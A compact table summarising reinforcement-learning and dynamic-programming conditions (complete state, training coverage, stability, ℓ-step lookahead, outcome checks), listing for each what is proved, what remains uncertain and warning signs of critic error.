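| Condition | What is proved | What remains uncertain | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state is complete | Greedy choices on the exact J maximise long-run U | Whether an unrecorded variable matters | Past events or treatments still predict the critic's errors |
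| Training covers the states visited | For a linear critic and a fixed policy, TD(λ) converges to within (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) times the best possible error | Neural critics, changing policies and actions not taken | The policy enters states that are rare in the data, or the data don't determine every weight |
| The system is stable | Exact sweeps converge to J, and some methods with bounded errors keep the state near its target | Whether a real network's errors stay within the assumed limits | The undiscounted cost-to-go falls by less than the cost just paid, or its estimate is negative |
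| Decisions look ℓ steps ahead | With an exact model, the loss is at most 2γˡε/(1 − γ), with l = ℓ | How fast the model's errors accumulate | Predicted states differ from later ones, or the choice keeps changing with the planning depth |
| Someone checks the outcomes | Average realised totals equal the policy's true value | The value of actions that the policy never takes | Totals are consistently above or below the predictions for a group of states |
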